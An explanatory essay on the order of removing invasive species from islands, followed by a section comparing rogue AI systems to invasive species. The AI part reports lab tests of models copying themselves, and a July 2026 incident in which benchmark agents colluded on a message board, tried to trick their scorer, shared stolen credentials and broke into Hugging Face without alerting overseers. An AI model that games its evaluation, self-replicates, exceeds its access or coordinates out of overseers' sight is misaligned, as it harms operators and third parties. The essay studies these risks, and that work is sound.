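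### A predator and its introduced prey

Bode, Baker and Plein (2015), in *Eradicating down the food chain*, consider an island where an invasive predator eats two prey species, one invasive and one endemic (found nowhere else). Managers want to eradicate both invaders without losing the endemic species, and have a limited budget to divide between the two eradications. Bode and colleagues look for the best spending schedule using dynamic control theory, the mathematics of making a series of decisions when each one changes the conditions for the next.

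Textbook predator and prey equations give a simple form of the problem. Write E for the endemic prey, V for the invasive prey and P for the predator:

```
dE/dt = r_E·E·(1 − E/K_E) − a_E·P·E
dV/dt = r_V·V·(1 − V/K_V) − a_V·P·V − c_V·V
dP/dt = P·[b·(a_E·E + a_V·V) − m] − c_P·P

budget:  c_V/q_V + c_P/q_P ≤ B
```

As before, r is a growth rate and K a carrying capacity. The a's measure how readily a predator catches each prey, b converts food into young predators, and m is the predators' death rate. The managers choose c_V and c_P, the rates at which they kill each invader. One unit of money buys a kill rate of q_V or q_P, and B is the yearly budget. They aim to bring V and P to zero while keeping E high enough to persist.

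Bode and colleagues conclude that managers should spend their whole budget on the predator first, then shift it to the invasive prey. A gradual shift is best, but an abrupt one is nearly as good. Targeting both species at once is "substantially suboptimal". They find that the same schedule suits any island with this food web, whatever the species.

The equations show why the predator should be removed first. Killing it helps the endemic prey immediately, whereas killing the invasive prey first exposes the endemic prey to hyperpredation. The invasive prey may multiply once the predator is gone, but that doesn't hurt the endemic prey, because the equations include no competition between the two.

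An invented example shows the problem with splitting the budget. Suppose an island has 50 predators and 5,000 invasive prey. A full team working on one invader kills at a rate of 1.5 a year, which would remove 78% of a non-breeding population in a year. Surviving predators breed at a rate of 0.1 a year, and surviving prey, which start at their carrying capacity, breed at up to 0.5. A predator-year, meaning one predator alive for one year, is a rough measure of the danger to the endemic species.

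| Plan | Last predator killed | Last invader killed | Predator-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator first, then prey | 2.8 years | 10.9 years | 35 |
| Half the team on each until the predators are gone, then all on prey | 6.0 years | 12.1 years | 75 |
| Prey first, then predator | 10.9 years | 10.9 years | Up to 440 |

Splitting the team takes longer and more than doubles the danger. At carrying capacity the prey only replace their losses, but once hunters thin them, the survivors breed faster. Half a team then uses up to two-thirds of its effort to offset births. In the last plan, some predators would probably starve or leave before the team reached them, so 440 is a maximum. Those that stayed would each kill more of the endemic prey.

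The example assumes that doubling the effort doubles the kill rate. Baker and Bode note in their review that returns typically diminish as managers spend more. If the kill rate rises only with the square root of effort, the split plan finishes in 9.7 years, sooner than removing the predator first, but it still leaves 51 predator-years instead of 35. So the case for removing the predator first is strongest when the endemic species is close to extinction, and weaker when the main concern is how long the project takes.

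### A top predator and a smaller one

The later model covers the combination that most worries island managers, an invasive top predator and an invasive mesopredator that both eat a native species, such as cats and rats that eat seabirds. It also uses differential equations and a shared budget. Removing both invaders together gives the native species the best recovery. Removing them one at a time can be cheaper, but the cheaper plans risk a poor recovery. Which invader is cheaper to remove first depends mainly on whether the smaller predator prefers the native species or other food.

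The advice differs here because the invader left behind eats the native species itself. Additional rats kill chicks, whereas additional pigs don't directly kill foxes.

The invented island with ten cats, used above to explain loop analysis, shows how much the smaller predator's diet matters to the birds. If the rats' intrinsic growth rate is 0.5, the island has 300 rats with the cats and 500 without them. The table gives how much the predators together lower the seabirds' yearly growth rate.

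| Invaders left on the island | Rats eat many birds (toll of 0.0006 each) | Rats eat mostly seeds (toll of 0.0001 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and rats | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Rats only | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cats only, with the same diet as before | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Where rats eat many birds, removing the cats first makes things slightly worse, and removing the rats first looks much better. It is better to remove the cats first where rats eat mostly seeds. However, the third row assumes that cats don't eat more birds when the rats are gone. If each cat took three times as many, the toll would be 0.30, and removing the rats first would be no better than removing the cats first on the island with bird-eating rats. Removing both makes it unnecessary to know the rats' diet or how the cats would respond.

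Baker and Bode turn the two results into rules that need very little data. If the invaders are a predator and its prey, managers should remove the predator first. If they are a top predator and a mesopredator, it is generally best to remove them together. It is still unclear whether similar rules hold for larger food webs.

### Pigs, eagles and foxes on the Channel Islands

Bode and colleagues tested their schedule on the pigs, golden eagles and island foxes of California's Channel Islands, a food web which Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp had described in *Golden eagles, feral pigs, and insular carnivores* (2001). The eagles arrived on their own, but they fit the model's role of invasive predator.

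On Santa Cruz Island, the fox population fell from 1,500 to 65, according to UC Davis' 2003 account *Fox or Eagle*. A later estimate puts it at 137 in 2001. On San Miguel and Santa Rosa, the last few foxes survived only in captivity, and Santa Rosa's captive population began with 15 animals.

As emergency measures, the National Park Service and The Nature Conservancy trapped golden eagles and moved them off the islands, bred foxes in captivity, brought back bald eagles, and eradicated the pigs on Santa Cruz (Collins and Latta 2009, *Food habits of nesting golden eagles*). The Park Service had a duty to save the foxes, but golden eagles were also federally protected. In 2003 Courchamp, Woodroffe and Roemer published a model in which eagles took more foxes as pigs became scarcer. They concluded that managers had to remove every remaining eagle as well as the pigs, which could mean shooting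 any eagles that evaded the traps.

That proposal divided conservationists. High Country News quotes Josh Donlan, who co-authored the 2001 study, pointing out that wind turbines at Altamont Pass killed 40 to 60 golden eagles a year, a loss that society apparently accepted. Park Service officials told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that they had not decided to kill any eagles and that such a decision would need considerable study. They never shot any. Trappers instead worked harder, began firing nets from a helicopter, and had removed 44 eagles by 2006.

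Hunters killed 5,036 pigs in about 15 months in 2005 and 2006, when most of the eagles had gone. One pair of eagles, the Laguna pair, had escaped capture, and *Does the order of invasive species removal matter?* compares the pair's diet before and after the pigs disappeared. Researchers dug through the eagles' nests, identified the bones, and estimated the weight of each kind of prey.

| Share of the Laguna pair's prey, by weight | Before pig removal | After pig removal |
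|---|---|---|
| Island foxes | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Native birds | 3.4% | 48.5% |

The later nest held the remains of 13 foxes, some still wearing radio collars. At least six pairs had nested on the island before trapping. If six pairs had each killed 13 foxes in a year, the total would have been 78, or 30% of the 264 foxes on the island in 2006. Losses that large could easily have wiped out such a small population. The researchers estimated that as few as seven eagles could have caused the original decline.

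However, the evidence after pig removal comes from one nest, and the Laguna pair had eaten more foxes than its neighbours all along. Roemer, a co-author of the diet study, also helped build the models it supports. The researchers consider other explanations, such as the increase in foxes from 137 to 264 between 2001 and 2006. But foxes remained very scarce, whereas pigs had been about 20 times as abundant before hunters removed them all within 15 months. The loss of pigs is the most plausible cause of such a large change in diet, even if the exact percentages would not hold for other eagles.

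*Rescuing ecosystems from extinction cascades through compensatory perturbations* (2011) states that food-web models determined the order of removal. The models seem to have played a smaller role, since trappers began moving eagles in 1999, before the main models appeared. Still, the models gave managers a strong reason to finish removing the eagles before the pigs were gone.

The foxes recovered quickly. In an interview, *Revisiting Roemer et al. 2002* (Sridhar 2017), Roemer reports that the federal government removed the three northern subspecies from the endangered list in 2016, and that officials described this as the fastest recovery of any mammal under the Endangered Species Act. It is hard to say exactly how much the order of removal contributed, because managers also bred and released foxes over the same years.

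Wittmer (2013) uses the foxes as evidence for reducing predators and their alternative prey simultaneously. But eagle trapping and pig killing overlapped only at the end of a seven-year effort against the eagles. The sequence was close to Bode and colleagues' ideal, with nearly all the early effort on the predator and a later shift to its prey. Wittmer's other cases do support reducing both predators and prey. Reducing predators alone helped rare prey only until control stopped and the predators returned, while reducing an abundant prey alone led to more predation on huemul, an endangered deer in Chilean Patagonia.

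Managers released 61 bald eagles on Santa Cruz between 2002 and 2006, hoping that these territorial birds would protect foxes by keeping golden eagles away. Researchers later found bald eagle feathers beside fox carcasses on Santa Rosa, so some of the released birds may have been killing foxes. Roemer nevertheless thought in 2016 that the bald eagles had probably helped the foxes recover by deterring golden eagles.

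### The turkeys that might have replaced the pigs

Santa Cruz still had wild turkeys, another possible food for eagles. The state's wildlife agency had released seven there for hunting in 1975. Their numbers stayed at about 40 to 50 for two decades, then rose sharply in the early 2000s, before hunters removed the pigs.

Nobody knows why the turkeys increased. Removing the sheep may have helped, since native scrub and oaks then spread (as fennel did in the grassland) and gave turkeys more food and cover. Foxes may also have eaten fewer eggs and chicks after their population collapsed. Pigs raided turkey nests and competed with turkeys for food, so managers expected turkeys to keep increasing once the pigs were gone.

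The Nature Conservancy feared that turkeys would replace pigs as food for golden eagles and so keep eagles on the island. No direct evidence showed that turkeys had harmed the foxes, but the managers acted anyway because foxes could have died while they waited for evidence, and the flocks were growing harder to remove.

The team prepared the whole operation before killing any turkeys. In autumn 2006 they put out cracked corn at fixed times to draw the birds into open, grassy places, then dropped large nets over them. Five drops caught 222 birds. Shooters killed another 87, firing only when they expected to kill every bird in a group, since a survivor would learn to avoid people. The team sterilised 24 of the netted birds, fitted them with radio transmitters, and released them to lead shooters to any turkeys still hiding. The last ten untagged birds shot were with these "Judas" turkeys.

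Animal rights campaigners sued soon after the work began, but a court dismissed the case within two months. One lame hen escaped the main operation and died in 2008 without raising young, and nobody has confirmed a new turkey since October 2007.

Eagles still killed foxes occasionally in 2007 and later, which suggests that golden eagles continued to visit. They might have stayed longer with hundreds of turkeys to eat. That remains unproven, because the turkeys were gone before anyone could see how the eagles would respond. But removing 300 flocking birds was a small job compared with relocating eagles again, so the precaution was reasonable.

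### Predator first on Macquarie

Staff on Macquarie Island also removed the predator first, taking out the cats about 11 years before the rabbits. Seabirds began returning once the cats were gone, so the first stage went well by the goal used in Bode and colleagues' model.

The model is designed to protect an endemic animal and does not include vegetation, so it would not have counted the damage that made the island notorious. In the model, more rabbits are harmful only because they feed the cats and take longer to remove. After the last cat dies, rabbits could strip every slope without changing the result. Where the invasive prey is a grazer, managers would need to add an equation for the plants and set a minimum for plant cover as well as for seabirds. That would favour shifting money to the rabbits earlier, or using both teams together if the budget allowed.

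The rules also conflict on Macquarie, which had rats as well as cats and rabbits. Cats prey on rabbits, so the first rule calls for removing the cats before the rabbits. Cats are top predators and rats are mesopredators, so the second rule calls for removing them together. Planners in the 1990s could not have followed the second rule because no method existed for clearing rats from such a large island.

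The model also differs from Macquarie in how prey removal is funded. In the model, the budget is continuous, and all of it shifts to the prey as soon as that is worthwhile. On Macquarie, the governments didn't commit money to remove rabbits until seven years after the last cat died. Killing the predator first is much riskier when removing the prey depends on a grant that nobody has approved.

### How long can the gap be?

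When food is still plentiful, a released population that grows at rate r multiplies over a gap of T years by

```
e^(rT)
```

The harm done during the gap depends on how many animals were present in each year as well as on the final number. For every animal present at the start, the total is (e^(rT) − 1)/r animal-years. At a growth rate of 0.5, which is plausible for rabbits:

| Gap between removals | Growth in numbers | Animal-years for each animal at the start |
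|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 times | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 2.7 times | 3.4 |
| 4 years | 7.4 times | 13 |
| 6 years | 20 times | 38 |

Tripling the gap from two years to six causes about 11 times as much grazing. The figures are an upper limit for long gaps, because food eventually runs short. On Macquarie, the growth rate of 0.62 estimated above would multiply rabbits by 41 in six years, but they increased 13-fold in the counts used for that estimate.

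How much a released species multiplies depends only on its growth rate times the length of the gap between removals. At the growth rate of 3 used earlier, mice would multiply as much in one year as these rabbits would in six, but they usually run short of food before the year is over. If rats are removed two years before mice, the mice therefore have time to increase nearly as much as they can, and shortening the gap to one year would barely help. For fast breeders, the gap has to be only weeks, which in most cases means removing both species in a single operation.

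A gap between removals can also make the second one take longer. If a population grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and hunters remove animals at a rate of 1.5 a year, each year of growth before hunting starts adds about half a year of hunting, so a six-year gap adds about three years. The cost of dropping bait from a helicopter, as on Macquarie, depends mostly on the area rather than the number of animals.

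The release begins before the predator is gone, since its prey can respond as soon as the predator becomes scarce. A manager who waits until the first removal is officially complete to start planning the second has already lost part of the time available.

Proving that the first invader is gone can take up more of it. Baker and Bode describe how the team on Santa Cruz declared the pigs eradicated once the estimated probability reached 95%. They discuss an alternative to such a fixed threshold, in which managers stop searching once

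```
cost of another search > chance that animals remain × cost of stopping too early
```

If there is a 5% chance that a few cats survive and a premature announcement would cost A$10 million, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than A$500,000. If a second invader is multiplying, the damage it does during the search should be added to the search's cost. That may justify starting to remove the second invader while a few people keep looking for cats, which is how Bode and colleagues' gradual shift would work in practice. Stopping all work against the cats would be risky, since a few survivors could rebuild the population.

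### Removing them together

Macquarie's second operation, against rabbits, rats and mice, worked largely because one bait could kill all three. Running a single campaign also means paying only once for ships, helicopters and staff. Ruffino and colleagues argue that adding a species to a campaign usually costs little compared with the benefit. Their project on Bagaud shows that a joint programme can still need to remove species in a particular order.

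The team on Bagaud removed the rats first, to stop them carrying iceplant seeds into areas where people were pulling up the plants. Using earlier field studies, it timed the trapping to begin in September 2011, after the summer drought, when rats breed little, food is short and bait is more attractive. The team set 886 traps across the island and laid poison only after 13 days, once the catch had fallen to one or two rats per 100 traps a night. Trapping first reduced the amount of poison needed.

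The best time to remove iceplants was October to February, outside the flowering and fruiting season. Workers pulled up 40 tons by hand from 18,000 square metres because reserve law barred herbicides that might kill native plants. They also removed the dead litter, which could hold more than three-quarters of the plants' seeds, although this increased erosion. Earlier surveys had found no other introduced plants or arthropods with a high potential to invade, so the risk of a surprise effect was lower than on many islands.

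Australia's Lord Howe Island removed its cats long before it tackled its rodents. In 2019 its managers baited ship rats and mice together. They first took many of the island's woodhens into captivity, because these flightless native birds would have eaten the bait. Rats reappeared in 2021, and staff had to hunt them down in a second effort. The woodhens increased from a few hundred before the baiting to more than 1,000 within about four years. Releasing the captive birds could not explain such a large increase, although wet years may also have helped.

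On Amsterdam Island, cat control had stopped decades earlier amid fears about rats and mice. French authorities chose to target all three species in one campaign, with a bait drop in 2024, an approach consistent with the second model's results. The usual two-year wait before declaring rodents gone would run until 2026. A wildfire in early 2025 burned about half the island, so even if all three species are gone, researchers will find it hard to separate the effect of their removal on plants from that of the fire.

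### What forces managers to take turns

Cost is the most common reason for removing invaders in a particular order, but the best next step isn't always to remove the cheapest species on the same island. *Prioritizing eradications on islands* (Helmstedt, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) compared 23 possible packages of eradications on four Australian islands, including Macquarie. For some budgets, the best plan left an invader on one island in order to remove a more harmful one from another. The species left behind was often the mouse, because eradicating mice was expensive and unlikely to succeed. Leaving mice can be a sensible use of limited money, but if the same package removes rats, the budget should allow for the increase in mice that may follow. Including mice also costs less when bait for rats is already being spread over the whole island.

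Baker and Bode point out that fixed costs, such as keeping a ship or a camp available, favour short projects, while diminishing returns favour long ones. The balance varies between islands. On a remote island with high fixed costs, splitting the work into separate expeditions wastes money and creates the gaps in which other species multiply.

Sometimes no method exists for removing one of the invaders. On Christmas Island, managers can remove the cats but not the rats, so they rely on a trigger for starting local rat control. Waiting for a rat removal method that may never come would lead to more tropicbird deaths than removing the cats is likely to cause.

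Control methods for different species can also need different conditions. Feral cats in arid Australia eat bait only when they are hungry, which generally happens in droughts. Managers can forecast this from rainfall and prey numbers only about six months ahead, so a plan to bait cats and another species in the same month may fail for one of them. Poison also reaches native animals, as it did on Macquarie in 2010, so managers may have to wait for a season when vulnerable birds are away.

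Dividing an island into sections lets teams remove invaders in sequence without leaving one invader alone across the whole island. Teams on Santa Cruz and on Dirk Hartog Island, off Western Australia, built fences across the island and cleared one section at a time. Later analyses suggest that the fences lowered the cost and the risk of an expensive overrun. Fences can hold pigs or goats but not eagles, and few can hold rats or mice.

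Public acceptance and lawsuits can also affect the order. On an inhabited island, a bait drop has to take account of children, pets, livestock and food, and residents may accept cat trapping years before they accept poison over their homes. Opponents can also stop or slow one part of a joint plan. The Park Service faced lawsuits over both the pigs on Santa Cruz and the rats on Anacapa, a neighbouring island, where two men paddled ashore and scattered pellets of vitamin K, an antidote to the poison. If a court halts a predator-first plan after the predator is gone, its prey can multiply until the case ends. Settling the permits for both removals before starting either would reduce that risk.

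## Could removing one rogue AI system release another?

Removing one invasive species from an island can release another when one eats the other or both depend on the same food. Several researchers now compare AI systems that escape human control with invasive species. If the comparison holds, shutting down one such system could let another grow. Nobody has observed this, and no AI system has been confirmed to sustain its own population outside human control. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, a large incident in July 2026 and the behaviour of criminal software.

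### Rogue AI systems in 2026

A rogue AI system acts outside human control and against what its operators or society would allow. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" more narrowly, as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The broader definition suits this question better, because a system could take over computers and money long before it could threaten everyone. A program that carries out a criminal's orders isn't rogue in either sense, although the criminal may lose control of it.

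An AI system spreads most directly by copying itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the software that runs the model and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it processes information.

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI models can copy themselves to another computer and published the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). According to Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the group put several models in a closed network and told them to copy themselves to another computer. Some succeeded without human help, but the researchers had planted the weaknesses that the models exploited.

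Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert whom Landymore quotes, knew of no such copying outside a laboratory and thought that moving 100-gigabyte files through a monitored company network would expose the system. Another expert, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs so much hardware to run. Both objections weaken as smaller models improve. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the hardware for running a leading model costs around a million dollars, but still offers a personal guess that models will be copying their own weights by the end of 2027.

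AI agents have already broken limits set by their operators without copying themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

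### Who has compared AI with invasive species?

Sourbut, who writes about AI and computer science, drew the comparison after a trip to Australia. He argues that anything able to reproduce by itself is very hard to call back, so people should think very carefully before letting AI systems reproduce even partly on their own. His main example is the cane toad. Sugar growers brought in about a hundred toads to eat the beetles in their cane, but the beetles lived high on the stalks, out of the toads' reach. The toads then spread across Queensland and beyond, poisoning native predators.

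Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a related argument in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026 about "evolvable AI", systems that copy themselves with variations, so that the better copies spread. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they point out that AI systems and people already draw on the same energy, computing power and data. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes gating replication, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary reports that they want humans to keep complete central control of it. *Modelling the Threat from AI* also argues that self-reproducing, energy-seeking agents could become invasive at well below superhuman intelligence.

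The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July. According to *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, his reply is titled *Domesticated, not feral* and claims that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. If people still decide which models get copied, there are no wild populations for a takedown to release.

These arguments are mainly about how AI systems might spread and how hard they would be to remove. Two theoretical papers come closer to the question of what happens to a second population when people remove the first. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes lineages of agents that compete for computing capacity and credentials. It points out that a safeguard can shrink a population while changing which lineages survive, much as an antibiotic can leave the resistant bacteria. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts the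 equations of population growth to groups of cooperating agents. Neither paper reports observations of rogue populations.

### Three conditions for a release

Competition and predation on islands suggest that removing one rogue AI system would release another only if there were more than one population, the removed one had been limiting the other, and the survivor could use whatever the removal freed.

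Two groups of agents count as separate populations here if one could survive the takedown of the other. Groups that depend on the same stolen account are not separate, because closing the account would stop both. Judging from how technology spreads, several separate populations could well exist one day. Bengio argues that once the recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, one or a few people would be enough to build one, and the same access would let others build more.

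The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because two populations can live in the same place and even fight without either determining how large the other gets. Removing cats does little to rat numbers if the rats were already short of food, and removing one AI system would do little to help another that was limited mainly by defenders catching it. A rogue AI system's growth could be limited by the supply of hijacked computers, stolen accounts and money, by the attention of defenders, or by direct attacks.

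### Hijacked computers

Criminals already compete for hijacked computers. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, such as home routers and TV boxes, that its operators control from command servers, often to flood websites with traffic. Several botnets spread among the same badly secured devices, and some remove their rivals. In March 2026, network-security researchers at Nokia Deepfield reported a new botnet that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and aggressively removed competing malware, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*.

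Eviction shows that two botnets compete for the same devices, but whether either limits the other's numbers depends on how many vulnerable devices neither has taken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that botnet A holds 60,000 devices, botnet B holds 30,000, and B grows in proportion to the number of vulnerable devices that neither has taken.

| Vulnerable devices in total | Untaken before A's removal | Untaken after it | B's growth speeds up by |
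|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 910,000 | 970,000 | 7% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,910,000 | 9,970,000 | 0.6% |

So B gets a large release only where the two botnets had already infected nearly all the vulnerable devices. The table's figures also depend on A's devices staying vulnerable, as they would if police seized the command servers and nobody repaired the devices. If manufacturers or owners fixed all 60,000, B would still have only 10,000 left to infect, and the third condition would fail.

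A 2025 takedown seems to fit the first row. On 6 August, police arrested the author of a botnet called RapperBot. According to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*, a rival called Aisuru "quickly expanded to fill the gap", and by September its attacks exceeded 11 terabits per second, a record at the time.

Another explanation for Aisuru's growth is a weakness in the update server of Totolink, a router maker. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* linked the botnet to that weakness and put its size at about 300,000 devices. Aisuru would have gained routers this way whether or not RapperBot was still running. The size of an attack is also a poor measure of how many devices a botnet has, just as a fall in petrel chicks is a poor measure of how many rats there are. Eleven terabits per second from 300,000 devices is about 37 megabits each, so a botnet could set a new record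 without growing, by using more of each device's connection.

A surviving system can also seem to grow because criminals or their customers have switched to it. Suppose that A carried out 60 attacks a day for paying customers and B carried out 30. After police stop A, B carries out 60. B seems to have doubled, but if the extra 30 attacks were for A's old customers, B may have gained no devices, and the total has fallen from 90 to 60. The same problem arises with ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files for payment, because the people who carry out their attacks can move to another gang. FastNetMon describes Kimwolf as Aisuru's successor, so some of Kimwolf's growth may be the same operation continuing under a new name. To establish a release, researchers would need counts of infected devices before and after, and evidence that the survivor took over devices that its rival had lost.

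In March 2026 a coordinated operation tested a different approach and took down Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets together. *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the four had infected more than three million devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* estimates that the operation cut Aisuru's daily attack volume by about 66%, and that the operators carried on with fewer servers. Nokia's researchers had reported the new TV-box botnet on 18 March, just before the takedown, so the takedown can't have created it. It may have picked up some of the devices that the four botnets lost, but the reported figures don't show whether it did.

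The botnet evidence shows that programs compete for machines and that a rival can grow soon after a takedown. It doesn't establish that the takedown caused the growth, or that the same would happen with AI systems. A TV box can't run a large AI model, so a rogue system would need servers with specialised chips. These are far scarcer, so two systems could use up the supply sooner than two botnets would. But O'Reilly's objection suggests that defenders would catch today's systems long before they used up the supply, so removing a rival would help the survivor very little.

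### Accounts, money and defenders

Crawley and Tanaka point out that rogue agents could also use stolen credentials to run more agents through a commercial AI service, without needing their own hardware. Two groups using the same stolen account would compete directly, since each would use up credit the other needed. If the provider closed the account, neither group could use it, so the survivor would gain nothing. The survivor would gain only if responders shut down the first group's agents but missed the accounts, passwords or money it had collected.

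Competition for money seems a weaker limit. Criminals have many possible victims, so a small group that steals from some of them leaves plenty for another group. Competition would matter more if both groups depended on the same few victims or on the same intermediaries to turn stolen funds into computing power. No one has measured either kind of competition between AI systems.

Removing one rogue AI system could make another easier to catch, which is the opposite of a release. Investigators have limited time, and while they deal with one system, another may escape notice. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and about US$400,000 in AI usage credits, and they still relied on unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. A second large incident in the same month would have competed for the same people. Removing the first system would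 then have freed them to pursue the second, much as a predator switches prey in hyperpredation.

The other possibility is that a conspicuous system keeps everyone on guard. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its development work to strengthen its safeguards, and more than 100 companies signed an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Such precautions would also hold back quieter systems, which could grow if defenders relaxed once the conspicuous one was gone.

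Crawley and Tanaka's basic equation shows how small a change would be enough. In each interval of time, a population's growth rate is

```
κ·p − μ
```

where p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of new agents that each existing one adds after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost to shutdowns and other causes. Suppose that κ is 1 and p is 0.10. While defenders are alert, they remove 15% of the agents per interval, and a population of 1,000 falls to about 370 after 20 intervals. If the loss drops to 8%, the same population grows to about 1,490. The values are invented. That defences tighten after an attack is an observation, but no one has shown that a second AI system grew because they relaxed.

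### Systems that attack or report each other

One rogue system might limit another by disabling it or reporting it. Reporting has a criminal precedent. XLab describes leaks about the Aisuru botnet that tagged Interpol and Totolink, clearly to get it taken down. The July incident offers little sign of such reporting among AI agents. Axios reports that of about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. At least one refused to take part. The LessWrong page for the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, includes the reasoning of an agent that stayed out after judging another agent's activity malicious.

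People might also create the rivalry deliberately. In *How to kill a rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer discusses releasing a specialised program against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. One version, "digital vermin", would colonise networks and compete with the rogue system for computing resources. Another, a hunter-killer program, would attack it directly. Vermeer calls the idea speculative and warns that people could lose control of the new program too.

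This plan could create the conditions for a surprise effect, because there would be two populations designed to compete for the same machines. Once the rogue AI was gone, the vermin could spread to the machines it had occupied, as an introduced predator might spread after eating the pest it came to control. Sourbut's cane toads are the obvious warning, although he also mentions a moth that suppresses prickly pear in Australia with little damage to native plants. The moth eats very little else, and it would be much harder to restrict a self-modifying program so narrowly when it needs general computing power.

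### Agents that cooperate

The strongest evidence against release comes from how OpenAI's agents behaved in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to attempt a benchmark of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. One set up a message board, and others found it.

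METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the research would be widely useful and their general inclination to help "peers".

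The agents shared things that rivals might have kept to themselves. One that found working Hugging Face credentials posted them to the board. Others risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would teach the group something useful, often when they had little computing budget left or believed their attempt could no longer count. Two rogue groups like this might pool what they had instead of suppressing each other.

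However, these agents had little to compete for. OpenAI supplied each agent's computing budget, and one agent's success did not lower another's score. When they shared scarce infrastructure, they behaved more like competitors. They developed rules for taking turns, and METR found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The incident shows that agents can cooperate without permission when they lose little by it. It is much weaker evidence of how systems from different developers would behave if they needed the same servers to survive.

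Some of these agents disappeared together, which gives a rough idea of what a partial removal does. A large fraction of the runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the central coordinators it had identified were among the runs that had ended by that morning. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though METR gives the lack of useful results as another reason for the fall. The remaining agents did not expand to replace the lost ones, but they couldn't have used the freed computing budgets, since OpenAI decided how many agents ran. This is therefore evidence that losing coordinators can weaken a cooperating group, but it doesn't test the third condition.

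Crawley and Tanaka's model shows why removing a partner could even finish off the survivor. They assume that a larger group is more likely to succeed at each joint attempt to add agents. If N_ref is the size of a group that researchers have tested, p_ref is its chance of success, and β measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows, then the population must exceed

```
N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)
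```

to keep growing. In one of their examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, a population needs a 20% chance to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463 agents. Suppose two groups of 300 work together. Their joint chance of success is 20.7%, and they grow. If responders remove one group, the other's chance is 18.8%, and it declines. On an island, this would be like removing the rats that spread iceplant seeds.

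The model can't show which outcome is more likely because it assumes that computing power and credentials never run short, so removing one system frees no resources for another. Crawley and Tanaka say that growth per agent would have to depend on population size if resources became scarce, but they don't claim that present populations are near the threshold. OpenAI's published data on cyber tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents, far fewer than the 1,200 that used the message board. Cadotte shows that two lineages which would each decline alone can grow when they interact, so removing one could also help responders by causing the other to decline.

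### One population or several?

Copies of one model may also behave as a single population. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July incident mainly to one internal research prototype. Agents built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses and habits, so a measure that works against one may work against all, leaving no second population to be released. Agents that depend on one company's service would also stop together if the company cut off access.

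Recovery of the same population after a partial removal is easy to mistake for the release of another. If responders shut down 900 of 1,000 copies of a rogue AI system and the last 100 multiply, the takedown was incomplete, as a cat eradication would be if a few cats survived. Aisuru's reduced operation after March 2026 is closer to recovery than to one botnet benefiting from another's loss. Responders could tell recovery from release by checking whether the growing agents have the same model, accounts and stored notes as those they removed.

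These checks would not always give a clear answer, because agents can pass on their work. Axios reports that the agent that founded the July message board was running out of computing budget when it handed its work to a successor with more resources. The successor then directed hundreds of other agents. At first it sent about a fifth of all assignments on the board, but by 11 July its share had fallen to about a twentieth as its own activity declined and other coordinators took over the Hugging Face work. New leaders therefore emerged within days among cooperating agents. If agents from a different model inherited a rogue system's tools, passwords and notes in the same way, they could form a new population that grew from what the old one left behind, without ever having competed with it.

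## In what order should action be taken against several rogue AI systems?

No published plan seems to set an order for shutting down several rogue AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the main proposals for regaining control of AI systems, many of them from RAND, and mentions none that sets an order. The closest remark is in a forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. In its scenario, people are less able to fight the rogue AI because they had already switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it.

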